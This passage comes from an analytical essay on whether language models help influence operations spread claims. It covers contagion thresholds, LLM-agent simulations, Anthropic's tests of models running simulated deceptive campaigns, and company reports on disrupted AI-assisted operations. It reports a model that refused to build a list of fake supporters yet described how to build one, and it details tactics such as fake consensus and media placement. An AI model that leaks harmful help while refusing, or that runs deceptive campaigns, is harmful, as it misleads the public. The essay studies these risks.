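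A second account in the feed also may not persuade people the way a second friend would. In the mobile-coupon experiment, shared friends were associated with greater influence, and a stranger usually has no friends in common with the user. Two strangers might still make a factual rumour more believable, but people learn little from strangers' support about whether their own friends would disapprove of a contested claim.

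### When fake engagement counts

Fake accounts can also like and repost one another's messages. Whether this makes real people more likely to see those messages depends on how a platform uses engagement. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, a message gains weight only from shares by accounts the user follows, so a thousand reposts within an isolated group of fake accounts would have no effect on anyone outside it.

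A recommendation system can use engagement from anywhere on the platform without simply adding up likes. In codepointer's account of X, the main score combines one other measure with 18 predicted probabilities of how the user will react to a post. Some of these lower the score, such as the probability that the user will block the author. Likes from fake accounts would matter here only if they changed the predictions for real people. If the fakes behave very differently from real users, the models may learn only that such accounts like one another's posts. If the fakes resemble a real community, the models might start recommending the posts to its members. The platform can also discard engagement from accounts it identifies as fake, and the published outline of the ranking steps doesn't show how much fake engagement remains.

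People can also respond to fake engagement directly. Truong and colleagues cite evidence that users are more likely to share posts that look popular. A high like count suggests that many people approve of a post, even if the reader can't see who they are. It could therefore make up for the absence of several known contacts, at least for people who mainly want to know whether a claim is credible. For someone worried about how friends will react, an anonymous total is probably a poor substitute.

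Fake engagement might also help a claim spread without exposing anyone to a fake account. If the engagement led a feed to recommend posts by real people who already make the claim, other users could see it from several authentic sources. Those sources could provide genuine social reinforcement even if the operator's accounts had no real followers.

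## What do language models add?

Language models can change the cost of an influence operation's text, how persuasive that text is, whether the operation's accounts appear to belong to separate people, and how much labour it takes to run them. A threshold is a number of sources, so only the appearance of separate people directly affects whether someone reaches it. The other changes matter if they expose someone to more sources or make a single source enough.

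### Posts, accounts and thresholds

Language models let each account post more often. A person with a threshold of two still counts one account as one source, however much it posts. Extra posts help the operator only when the person already follows two of the operator's accounts and misses most of what they write. If a follower has a 20 per cent chance of seeing any given post, the chance of seeing at least one post from each account is 4 per cent when both post once and about 80 per cent when both post ten times.

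More persuasive text raises p₁, the chance that one source is enough to persuade someone. Suppose everyone on a large random network has 20 contacts, and each adopter has a 1 per cent chance of persuading each contact. A hundred seeds would produce about 25 further adopters before the spread died out. If the chance were 2 per cent, they would produce about 65. If only the operator's accounts wrote that persuasively, and the people who repeated the claim still had a 1 per cent chance, the total would be about 50. The spread sustains itself only if p₁ passes about 5 per cent for everyone who repeats the claim.

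A reader who notices the same sentence under five names will probably count one source, so it matters that accounts look like separate people. Suppose readers accept each account as a real, separate person 30 per cent of the time, and judge each account on its own. Someone who sees two accounts then counts both 9 per cent of the time. If more varied writing doubles the acceptance rate to 60 per cent, they count both 36 per cent of the time, four times as often. In practice, these judgements are probably linked, since a reader who catches one fake may start to doubt the rest.

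Labour matters because a new fake account has no real followers and may need months of replies and small talk to win them. If so, a language model that does this work cheaply could matter more than one that writes better slogans.

### The swarm argument

Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors make the fullest case that language models change what operators can do, in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (*Science*, January 2026). They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with persistent identities and memories. The agents pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content, and they adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond. They need little human oversight and can work on several platforms at once. Older bot networks mostly repeated rigid scripts on manually set schedules.

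The harm most relevant to complex contagion is what Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus". A swarm plants a narrative in many separate communities and likes its own posts, so that a majority seems to agree. Schroeder and colleagues say people then revise their opinions more in response to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Centola would also expect apparent support from several different communities to reassure someone who fears disapproval. But this works only if accounts from several communities reach the same person. A swarm spread thinly over a hundred communities might expose most people to only one fake source each.

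Schroeder and colleagues add that fake agreement spoils the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's combined judgement to beat an expert's. The effect depends on people judging independently, so that their errors partly cancel out. When one operator runs a hundred accounts, readers may mistake that operator's judgement for a hundred independent ones.

Some of this rests on evidence. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a Russia-linked propaganda site that had started using AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such tools can expand output without making it less credible. They also cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones. Leaked documents suggest that operators want these capabilities. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the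 Chinese company GoLaxy seems to be using generative AI to build operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms they forecast as "conditional claims that may materialize", depending on how platforms reward coordinated messages. They acknowledge that the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They think it shows how cost and slow iteration limit campaigns run by hand, and that AI can help remove those limits. That is plausible, but the operation may have failed for a reason AI would not change, such as an audience that already mostly agreed with it. The preprint of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* is more cautious. It notes that field experiments find modest attitude shifts, if any, and predicts that human operators will keep steering swarms in the near term.

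The weakest claim is that agents can enter vulnerable communities and win followers there. Schroeder and colleagues cite a simulation by Truong and colleagues for it. But Truong and colleagues chose the rate of following themselves, so the simulation is not evidence that a language model can achieve that rate. Schroeder and colleagues also claim that swarms may tip norms into action, citing Centola's laboratory experiment on naming faces, in which the committed minority had a guaranteed audience.

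### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Sceptics reply that operators already had enough text but lacked people who would read it, trust it and pass it on. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, Renée DiResta (2026), who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but holds that it remains open whether the campaigns influence public opinion. She opens with the example of Iranian state propagandists who used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft doctrine for their campaigns. Such help saves staff time but doesn't bring accounts new followers.

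In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) could document that AI had increased the speed and scale of influence operations, but not that it had made them more sophisticated and deceptive, as researchers had expected. They call the output "AI slop" in the subtitle.

For complex contagion, the argument that distribution is the bottleneck is strong where posts travel only to followers. It is weaker where better content also helps posts reach people. An account that answers people patiently and in their own idiom may gain followers that a bot posting slogans would not, and a recommendation feed may show a stranger's post because its content suits the user. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model's conversations attract real followers, and whether the same people follow more than one of the fake accounts. To settle it, investigators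 would need to know how many real people followed each fake account and how many followed at least two, which post counts don't show.

### What persuasion experiments measure

There is good evidence that a language model can change people's minds in conversation. On a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss experiments in which chatbots durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence, and others in which conversational AI shifted voters' preferences between candidates. These results weaken any assumption that a single source can never change someone's mind.

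But these experiments don't measure p₁ for a social media campaign. Participants give the model sustained attention, which a passing post rarely gets. The experiments also measure private beliefs or preferences, which don't count as adoption, since a voter may warm to a candidate and tell nobody. Voters who do tell their friends won't reproduce the tailored conversation that persuaded them, so the model's advantage may be limited to the people it talks to. The model in the conspiracy experiments also had an easier task than spreading a false claim, because it was correcting false beliefs with evidence.

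Rozenshtein and colleagues also discuss a finding that suggests sharing may not depend on thresholds. People often share misinformation because they aren't thinking about accuracy. Someone who reposts a claim without asking whether it is true doesn't need a second source to confirm it, so many fake accounts repeating the claim would add little beyond extra exposure. This explanation fits careless reposts better than open endorsements in front of friends who may object.

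### Do people discount agreement that may be fake?

Experiments with one persuader cannot show what a second account adds, or whether people still give it weight once they suspect that the same operator runs both. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to overestimate the value of artificial consensus, partly because users often can't tell sophisticated bots from genuine activity. They also note growing public scepticism towards unverified content, which would make people less likely to overestimate it.

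People might discount agreement in several ways. If they ignore only the accounts they recognise as fake, an operation can regain the lost sources by imitating real people better. If they treat all strangers' agreement as a single source, a swarm of any size stays below a threshold of two sources. If they become suspicious of everyone, including real supporters, thresholds would rise for genuine movements too. This suspicion would follow from public knowledge of fake accounts, whether or not any particular campaign succeeded.

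A direct test would randomly show people the same contested claim from one, two or five unfamiliar accounts, and warn some of them that one operator might control several accounts. If the warning removed the extra effect of the later accounts but not the effect of the first, people would be discounting the agreement between accounts, not just the message. The test would have to measure public sharing, because people may privately believe a claim they would never repeat.

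In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Tathagata Banerjee and Nima Moghaddas told a language-model agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, then measured its probability of accepting the forecast too. When the prompt described the peers as experts, the agent had an even chance of accepting a plausible forecast once three of them had accepted it. When the prompt described them as unreliable, that took 9.4 peers. A second model almost never accepted a claim from unreliable peers. The models heavily discounted agreement among unreliable peers, but only because the prompt labelled them as unreliable, and no platform reliably labels sources for its users.

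### Networks of language-model agents

Once researchers know how one agent responds to its peers, they can connect many agents and watch a claim spread. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's networks of 30 agents, clustering raised the average share of believers from 43 to 67 per cent when a forecast was only just able to spread. The researchers also ran simulations in which agents could give up a belief. It took a fairly large group of permanent believers to persuade the rest, but once everyone believed, the belief survived without any pressure from that group. The difference between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to sustain it was largest for the least plausible claims. If people behaved the same way, removing the seed accounts after a campaign had succeeded would not undo the belief.

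*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used larger networks and political content. Each of its 1,000 agents ran on a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B. The prompt contained a short post about migration, gun rights or defunding the police, along with the number of contacts who supported it, and the agent had to decide whether to reshare the post. A randomly chosen fraction of agents shared it from the start. The others decided each time another of their contacts shared it.

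The tipping point was the fraction of agents that had to start as seeds for a post to reach at least half of the network. Across the four posts, it ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent on a random network with an average of five contacts each, and from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent on a network with a few highly connected hubs. Operators would therefore have needed about 56 to 206 seeds among 1,000 agents. The exception was "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", which needed only about 3 per cent on a sparser random network, because an agent with three contacts shared it 82 per cent of the time after one of them had. For the other posts, that chance was at most 23 per cent.

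The theory that Baumann and Starnini use implies that on a large random network where everyone has five contacts, about 2.4 per cent of people would have to be seeds under a strict threshold of two, and about 14 per cent under a threshold of three. The agents were therefore harder to tip than a population that waits for two sources. Even their lowest tipping point on that network would mean 590 scattered seeds in a similar community of 10,000. The 13 seeds in the earlier example were enough because everyone had 20 contacts, which makes overlap much more common.

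Agents with more contacts needed a larger number of them to share first, but a smaller fraction, so they followed neither an absolute threshold nor a fractional one. With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share once about six or seven had done so, or about 30 per cent. With 152 contacts, it took roughly 12 to 18, or about 10 per cent. When Baumann and Starnini instead gave every agent the same average response to a given fraction of contacts, they usually greatly underestimated how many seeds a cascade needed. The error was largest on the network with hubs.

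*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, including Schroeder, 2026) models something closer to a full campaign. The researchers built a simulated platform with 10,000 "civilian" agents and compared runs with and without 1,000 operator agents, which carried out a ten-phase campaign. The operators raised civilians' average trust in Russia by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, and their support for eating insects by the same amount. In a separate campaign, they lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. All three shifts were statistically clear across 13 pairs of runs, but small given that there was one operator for every ten civilians and about half of the civilians interacted with an operator's account. According to the researchers, civilians themselves relayed little content.

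IO Factory cannot show whether a second source has an extra effect on beliefs, because of how its designers set the rules. Each exposure shifts a civilian's belief by an amount that depends on the message's persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in the source and several other factors. One of these is a repetition weight,

r = max(ρ_min, ρⁿ),

where n is the number of times the civilian has already met the same item, ρ is a decay factor and ρ_min is the lowest weight allowed. If ρ is 0.5, a third encounter counts a quarter as much as the first, unless the minimum is higher. No factor counts separate sources. A reworded post starts again at full weight whether it comes from a new account or from the old one, so the rule rewards variety of text and not variety of people. Olejnik and colleagues say plainly that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion.

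### Why agents' thresholds are not people's

An agent's threshold depends partly on the instructions in its prompt. Baumann and Starnini told their agents to act as users who try to maximise engagement, which gives them a reason to follow the crowd. Banerjee and Moghaddas told theirs that they tend to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do. Agents they described as credulous accepted claims from a single peer, while those described as hardened never accepted any. An experimenter can therefore get almost any threshold by rewriting a few lines of the prompt, and the model's answers don't show which version resembles a given population.

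The agents also receive information that people lack. A prompt containing "2 out of 10" gives the exact number of supporters and, by implication, of those who have stayed silent. People have to infer both numbers from a feed that shows them only some posts. They may miss a friend's endorsement, or remember the claim but forget who made it.

Memory makes a further difference. Baumann and Starnini's agents decide afresh each time another contact shares the post, with no knowledge of having refused before. Suppose an agent would share with a probability of 10 per cent after one contact, 20 per cent after two and 30 per cent after three. By the time three contacts have shared, the chance that it has done so at some point is

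1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7),

or about 50 per cent. A person who has turned down a claim twice may well have settled on an answer, and would then be harder to persuade the third time.

Most simulations also give every agent the same model and persona. In Granovetter's crowd, the result can depend on a single person with an unusual threshold, so a population of near-identical agents leaves out much of the variation that decides whether a human cascade starts. The agents have no friends to lose either, so they risk disapproval only as far as the prompt or the model's training supplies that risk.

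Where comparable human data exist, the simulations match them poorly. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which the share of contacts who had to adopt before a user did so did not seem to depend on how many contacts the user had. For their agents, that share fell steeply as the number of contacts grew. The simulations are more useful for testing methods, since researchers can check a prediction against a cascade whose causes they all know. They also show how AI agents themselves behave, which will matter if people let agents share posts on their behalf, because the agents' thresholds will then help determine what spreads.

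### Can a model run a campaign unaided?

Anthropic tests whether its models could take over the work of running an influence operation. In the test, a model spends several simulated weeks on imitation social media platforms. It can open accounts, post and track the results, but it faces obstacles such as bans and rate limits. The two tasks are to reduce turnout for a candidate and to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic uses "helpful-only" variants, which have had less training to refuse harmful requests, so that the test measures ability rather than willingness.

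Scores have risen quickly. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the first version of the test, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in April 2026, met 59.5 per cent of the criteria in the turnout task and 42.1 per cent in the other. It also reports that the model still needed substantial human direction and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. Anthropic later revised the test and published median scores out of 32 at the highest difficulty in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

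| Helpful-only model | Depressing turnout | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic had judged Opus 5 to be well below the level needed for an autonomous operation. Mythos 5.1 scored only a few points more, but that put it in the range of what Anthropic calls Tier 2. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. It can also build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs over a long period without the target noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model scored close to the maximum and because Claude simulated the targets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a slightly lower score for that model than for Mythos 5.1 on the same test. *Fable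 and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card of a newer, stronger Anthropic model from November, which also covers influence campaigns.

The scores are good evidence that models can now do most of the routine work of a campaign, at least in a simulation. But the bottleneck is getting real people to follow and trust fake accounts, and a high score is weak evidence that models can do that, because the simulated users have the same shortcomings as the agents in the contagion studies.

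Operators also can't always use the abilities a model has. The fully trained versions of the models refused both tasks. In a separate test, however, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 repeatedly declined to construct a list of supporters with invented identities but, while declining, described how someone could construct one. Operators have mostly used weaker models so far. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos models.

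## Have AI-run operations spread beyond their own accounts?

Some AI-run operations have spread beyond their own accounts, mostly by getting their material into news outlets or onto the radio. Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed drew little or no response from real people. The companies see only part of what happens, though, and their reports usually show where a message appeared but not who repeated it.

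### The Breakout Scale

Breakout is the spread of an operation's content from accounts the operator controls to authentic users or media. Anthropic and OpenAI rate it on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Nimmo now investigates influence operations at OpenAI.

| Category | What investigators find |
|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform |
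| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media outside social media carry it |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Investigators can use the scale to compare operations using public evidence, without knowing whether the messages changed anyone's mind. It ranks the places a message has reached but does not count the people who adopted it.

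### What the companies have exposed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude.

| Operation | Accounts and outlets | Use of Claude | Observed engagement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Fake accounts on one platform | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | None from real people | One |
| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts | Wrote and rewrote news articles | Little, after at least 8,913 articles | Two |
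| Turkish company's platform for Malaysian elections | About 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site | Built the software, rewrote news, drafted dossiers | Operator's own figures in the millions, unverified | Two |
| Iranian opposition network | Its own media outlets, Instagram accounts, impersonation accounts | Wrote posts, chatted while posing as a real activist | Unconfirmed | Two |
| Iranian state-aligned institutions | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms, and foreign platforms | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | Sympathetic channels shared the content | Three |
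| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Wrote at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | No sign of a wider audience | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts, a front charity | Wrote briefings, reports and UN testimony | Unconfirmed | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | A radio station, Telegram channels, local news outlets | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts | Four |
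| Russian state media | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Wrote articles and broadcast captions | From about 2,000 views for a Telegram post to material used on air | None given |

OpenAI's 2026 cases come from four reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), its report on the International Burke Institute (August) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October). Johnson (2026) gives the ratings for the October cases in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

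| Operation | Accounts and outlets | Use of ChatGPT | Observed engagement | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Chinese campaigns on US technology policy (June) | Fake accounts, mainly on X | Wrote comments, made images | Little or none | One |
| International Burke Institute (August) | Institute accounts, apparent everyday users, Telegram channels | Wrote posts and replies, made logos | Few views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers on typical Telegram channels | Low Three |
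| Fish Food (February) | X and Telegram accounts, some openly linked to the Rybar network | Wrote and translated posts | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets in one batch | High Three |
| Trolling Stone (February) | Six Facebook pages, commenting accounts | Wrote and translated articles, wrote comments | Fewer than ten reactions to typical posts, but articles on Argentine news sites | Low Four |
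| No Bell (February) | Facebook pages, a fake scholar | Wrote posts and articles | One page with about 3,000 followers, articles on African news sites | Low Four |
| Bogus Bylines (October) | At least seven fake journalists | Helped to place articles | Almost 100 published articles, few reactions | Four |
| Dark Clark (October) | A false think tank with real staff | Wrote internal reports, faked leaked documents | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |

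All five operations rated Category Four or above involved news media, partly because content has to reach the media to enter Category Four. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports a comparison that doesn't depend on the scale. When OpenAI looked into the campaigns that the Russian and Iranian operators had described to their superiors, those that placed stories in established outlets seemed to have reached wider audiences than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

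When operations rely on fake accounts, their audience is often mainly other fake accounts. In one of the June cases, accounts from two clusters quoted the same post by an unrelated, verified X user within a few hours. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the post, and all of them appeared to be fake, with few or no followers. The French agency's X accounts also had fake personas among their early followers. These cases illustrate the follower gap, because such accounts can produce engagement without exposing any real people to the content.

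In most of these cases, people ran the operation and used a model for writing, paperwork or software. On 18 September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns in which AI agents opened and ran the accounts. The closest cases in Anthropic's report are the Bangladeshi operation, where one program requested fake stories in fixed batches and another scheduled the videos, and the Iranian opposition network, whose agent held live conversations. Anthropic found no wider audience for the videos and couldn't confirm how much real engagement the network's accounts drew. Automation saves labour, but it doesn't solve the main problem if that problem is distribution.

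Ratings have risen since 2024. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* covers OpenAI's first report of this kind, in which none of the five operations rated above Category Two. Operators may have become more successful, but investigators may also have started finding operations built around news outlets instead of fake accounts.

The ratings aren't entirely consistent either, so a difference of one category between two operations may mean little. OpenAI uses the low end of Category Three for operations that appear on several platforms and show some signs of breaking out to authentic audiences. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached anyone else. By OpenAI's standard, that sounds closer to Category Two. OpenAI's June report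 gives a rating of One, while CyberScoop reports that the two campaigns received ratings of One and Two.

### One batch of tweets, six accounts

Rybar is a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to it and called the operation Fish Food. The users mostly wrote prompts in Russian and asked for posts in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of these posts appeared on Rybar's website and social media accounts. The main user also requested batches of short English comments, and OpenAI found exact matches posted by X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar.

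Some of these accounts seemed to react to one another. Four Telegram channels posted comments from one batch, and the second post quoted the first while the fourth quoted the third. On another occasion, the user pasted in an article from REST Media, an outlet that researchers have linked to Rybar. The article accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. ChatGPT wrote a set of comments about it, and three Telegram channels each posted one with a link to the article.

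The same user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including a network of amplifiers and paid articles in French-language media. Another prompt concerned a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched these pitches and no mainstream news outlet amplifying the operation's posts. It placed Fish Food at the top of Category Three because the posts had spread widely across social media.

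In the same case, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship.

This is good evidence that AI-written text neither guarantees an audience nor prevents one. It is weaker evidence about how much followers matter. The larger account had roughly 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, or around 0.25 views per follower compared with 0.07 for the smaller account. The tweets were worded differently, X's recommendation system may have favoured the larger account, and some followers may have been inactive or fake. Six tweets are too few to separate these explanations. None of the tweets was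 written by a person, so the comparison can't show whether readers respond differently to AI text.

The comparison also doesn't show that anything spread from person to person. A large account reaches its followers directly, so a tweet can get 150,000 views without a single repost. To look for complex contagion, investigators would need to know how many people saw tweets from two or more of the six accounts, and whether those people were more likely to repeat the message than people who saw tweets from only one.

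It is also unclear whether the account with 600,000 followers is evidence of breakout. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the text reached the six accounts, some of which may also have posted material from elsewhere. If the operator controlled the large account, it was a seed account and its views count only as exposure. The operation did break out if the account belonged to an independent sympathiser, because it had then won over one person with a very large audience.

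### Getting into the news

The operation that OpenAI called Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its fake accounts mostly commented on the operation's own articles. The main exception was a series of complaints about Rolling Stone Argentina's coverage of Rudnev, which the accounts left under the magazine's music posts. One complaint, under a picture of a musician, got the reply "eh????". The operation got a high rating only because regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. OpenAI couldn't confirm how the outlets came to accept them.

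Three Facebook pages run by No Bell, which probably originated in Russia, also had almost no followers when Meta removed them, but African news sites published the operation's articles under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with this byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The photograph used for him also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

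Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation exposed in October, placed even more articles, in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. But Johnson reports that the articles often drew few comments or social media reactions. An operator who places an article has to convince only an editor, who then provides the audience. The operator doesn't have to find followers for fake accounts, but readers still have to decide whether to repeat the claim.

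State outlets already have an audience, and Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where they distributed the content. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The station already had listeners, so its reach shows little about what Claude added. Claude may have made the operation cheaper to run, since it also wrote employment contracts and recommended which employees to keep or fire.

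Dark Clark is the strongest recorded case of breakout. Its operators set up the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The centre recruited local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI called the centre the most complex front identity it had disrupted.

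The campaign mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation. A TikTok video falsely claimed that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine, and an Ecuadorian fact-checker reported on it in March. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the operators released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it.

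People may well have passed the water rumour on to one another. If so, it probably spread much like a simple contagion, because warning a friend about a water cut takes little effort and carries little social risk. The government's denial doesn't show how far the rumour had spread, because a government may deny a false claim after a few enquiries from journalists, before many people have repeated it.

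Dark Clark is also weak evidence for the power of AI-written text, because the centre's unwitting employees produced much of its published material themselves. The operators seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors.

### Why a high category need not mean contagion

Suppose a radio station has 100,000 listeners, and 1 per cent of them, or 1,000 adopters, repeat a false claim after hearing it on air. If each adopter persuades an average of 0.1 other people, about 111 more will adopt the claim before the spread stops. Nine in ten adopters will have heard it directly from the radio. The operation would be in Category Four even though the claim spreads poorly from person to person.

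A successful contagion can also get a low rating on the Breakout Scale. If a claim persuaded everyone in a close-knit forum but stopped there because no wide bridge connected the forum to other communities, the operation would remain in Category One. The scale is therefore least sensitive to complex contagion in close-knit communities, where such contagion should start most easily.

News coverage could still help a complex contagion. Suppose people need two sources and count a radio station as one of them. After a broadcast, each listener would need only one more source, such as a neighbour who repeats the claim. Long ties could then carry the claim between communities. This depends on listeners trusting the station and remembering what they heard.

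Some operators have tried to use media outlets to spread a claim from several sources. According to Anthropic, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles that a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated, so that the same story seemed to have independent confirmation. The outlets already had audiences, which most fake accounts lack. But a reader would have to follow at least two of them to see the claim twice, and Anthropic's report doesn't measure how many readers did or whether those readers were more likely to repeat it.

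### What the public record leaves out

The long list of failures includes only the AI-run operations that investigators found and chose to report. This selection could bias the record in either direction, so the list isn't enough to conclude that AI-run operations don't work.

Nobody knows whether investigators are more likely to find operations that spread beyond their own accounts or those that fail to, so the reported success rate could be too high or too low. Suppose that 10 out of 100 operations succeed. If the successful ones are more careful, investigators might find only 20 per cent of them but 60 per cent of the failures. They would then report two successes and 54 failures, a success rate of about 4 per cent. If successes instead attract attention, investigators might find 90 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the failures. They would then report nine successes and 27 failures,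 a success rate of 25 per cent.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so the nine operations it describes may be more elaborate than average. Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rate above 1 or 2.

An AI company also sees only the operators who use its models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, but the model refused. OpenAI learned of the campaign only because the user returned about two weeks later for help polishing a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese models that the organisation ran on its own computers, where no outside company could monitor their use.

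Operators also move between companies and return after bans. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI shared a tip about an operator who kept returning to its platform. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that was active again a year after the company first exposed it, and that used other companies' AI tools to make videos.

Many operations had little time to find an audience. Anthropic can often see an operation while the people behind it are still planning, and in several cases it intervened before they could build a following. Low engagement in those cases is weak evidence of how far the operation would have spread, because even a successful complex contagion can start very slowly.

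The French network's low engagement is stronger evidence of failure to spread than low engagement from an operation that had barely begun, because its websites had published thousands of articles and had probably had several months to find readers. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, but the operators registered the websites in mid-2025, and the report covers only disruptions from December onwards.

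Once content is published, the companies have to rely on public posts, news reports and information from other platforms to trace it. Investigators who search for exact wording can miss edited versions. In the Sputnik Moldova case, Anthropic found one exact match on Telegram, with about 2,000 views, but slightly changed headlines also appeared on RIA Novosti. Claims that spread in private messages or conversations are even harder to trace.

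The operators' own records don't supply the missing evidence, because operators have reasons to exaggerate. The Turkish company's dashboards showed millions of views for a Malaysian official's account. But the company was selling its services, and its software included a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. The figures may therefore not measure exposure, let alone adoption.

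Platforms may also have caused some of the failures. In the campaign against Takaichi, OpenAI found YouTube videos with no more than four views, and the most-viewed meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108. But the operator reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The campaign might have failed anyway, since its early posts drew almost no response, but its record can't show how well it would have done if the platforms had left the accounts alone.

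### Harm without spread

An operation can also do harm without reaching many people. The Iranian opposition network used Claude to study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and talk to his contacts inside Iran. The operators used those conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, but someone in Iran whose political views and arrest history are in such a file can be harmed however few reposts the operation gets.

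Harassment campaigns can also succeed with a small audience. The Chinese user in OpenAI's February report described a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such material was spreading on the Chinese internet. It was apparently meant to pressure Jie, which didn't require readers to share it.

Other operations may be aimed mainly at chatbots rather than people. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites covering 14 American states. Researchers believe the network is meant to get chatbots to favour particular candidates. A site with hardly any human readers could still do this if a chatbot repeated its claims to voters. Investigators would then have to test what chatbots tell people about the candidates instead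 of measuring human engagement.

The International Burke Institute could also have become more useful to its operators over time. Its posts drew few views, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* emphasises the infrastructure behind them, including a sovereignty index and a list of experts, some of whom had never heard of the institute. According to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting sites. A later campaign could have cited this material as independent support. That possibility is a reason to remove such an operation early, but it isn't evidence that the operation influenced anyone.

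### An operation that did reach people

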